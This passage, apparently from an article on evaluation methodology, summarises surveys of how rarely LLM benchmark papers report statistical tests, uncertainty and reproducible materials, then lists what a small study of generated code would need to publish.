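- In the review of 445 benchmark papers mentioned earlier, 16% included a statistical test.
- *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined papers from 2024 to 2026 in which language models judge the systems being compared. Where the question applied, about 20% reported replication and 46% reported uncertainty. A language model did the counting, and agreed with human checks about 88% of the time.
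- *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe their evaluations. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight disclosed the cost of running the models.

For comparison, Demšar found that between 19% and 48% of relevant papers at a leading conference reported deviations or confidence intervals each year from 1999 to 2003. The counts are too different to establish a trend, but they give no sign that reporting uncertainty has become standard. *Ask Which, Not How Good* notes that missing information doesn't mean a paper's conclusions are wrong.

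Published files must also be usable. Baltes and colleagues cite a study of 85 papers on language models from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Of the 18 papers that used OpenAI models and provided their materials, only five had materials complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results.

### What to publish

*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), which gives recommendations for studies that use language models to screen scientific literature, asks for the complete counts of correct and incorrect decisions for every model, data set and prompt, so that others can calculate the measures they need. For a small study of generated code, the following information would serve the same purpose:

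- The number of models, tasks, prompt wordings, generations per task and executions per program.
- The target of each score: these tasks or tasks of this kind.
- The order of the runs, including any shuffling, and when each session took place.
- The length of pauses, the number of warm-up runs and any temperature limits.
- The machine, its settings, and what the timer or energy tool includes.
- The number of wrong answers, crashes, timeouts and invalid outputs, and how the averages treat them.
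- The method behind each interval, its confidence level, and the unit of resampling, such as the task or a cluster of tasks.
- The number of models, prompts and settings tried, including those left out of the paper, and when the researchers chose the baseline.
- The raw data, with one row per execution that identifies the model, task, prompt and generation, along with the prompts, the generated programs and the analysis code.
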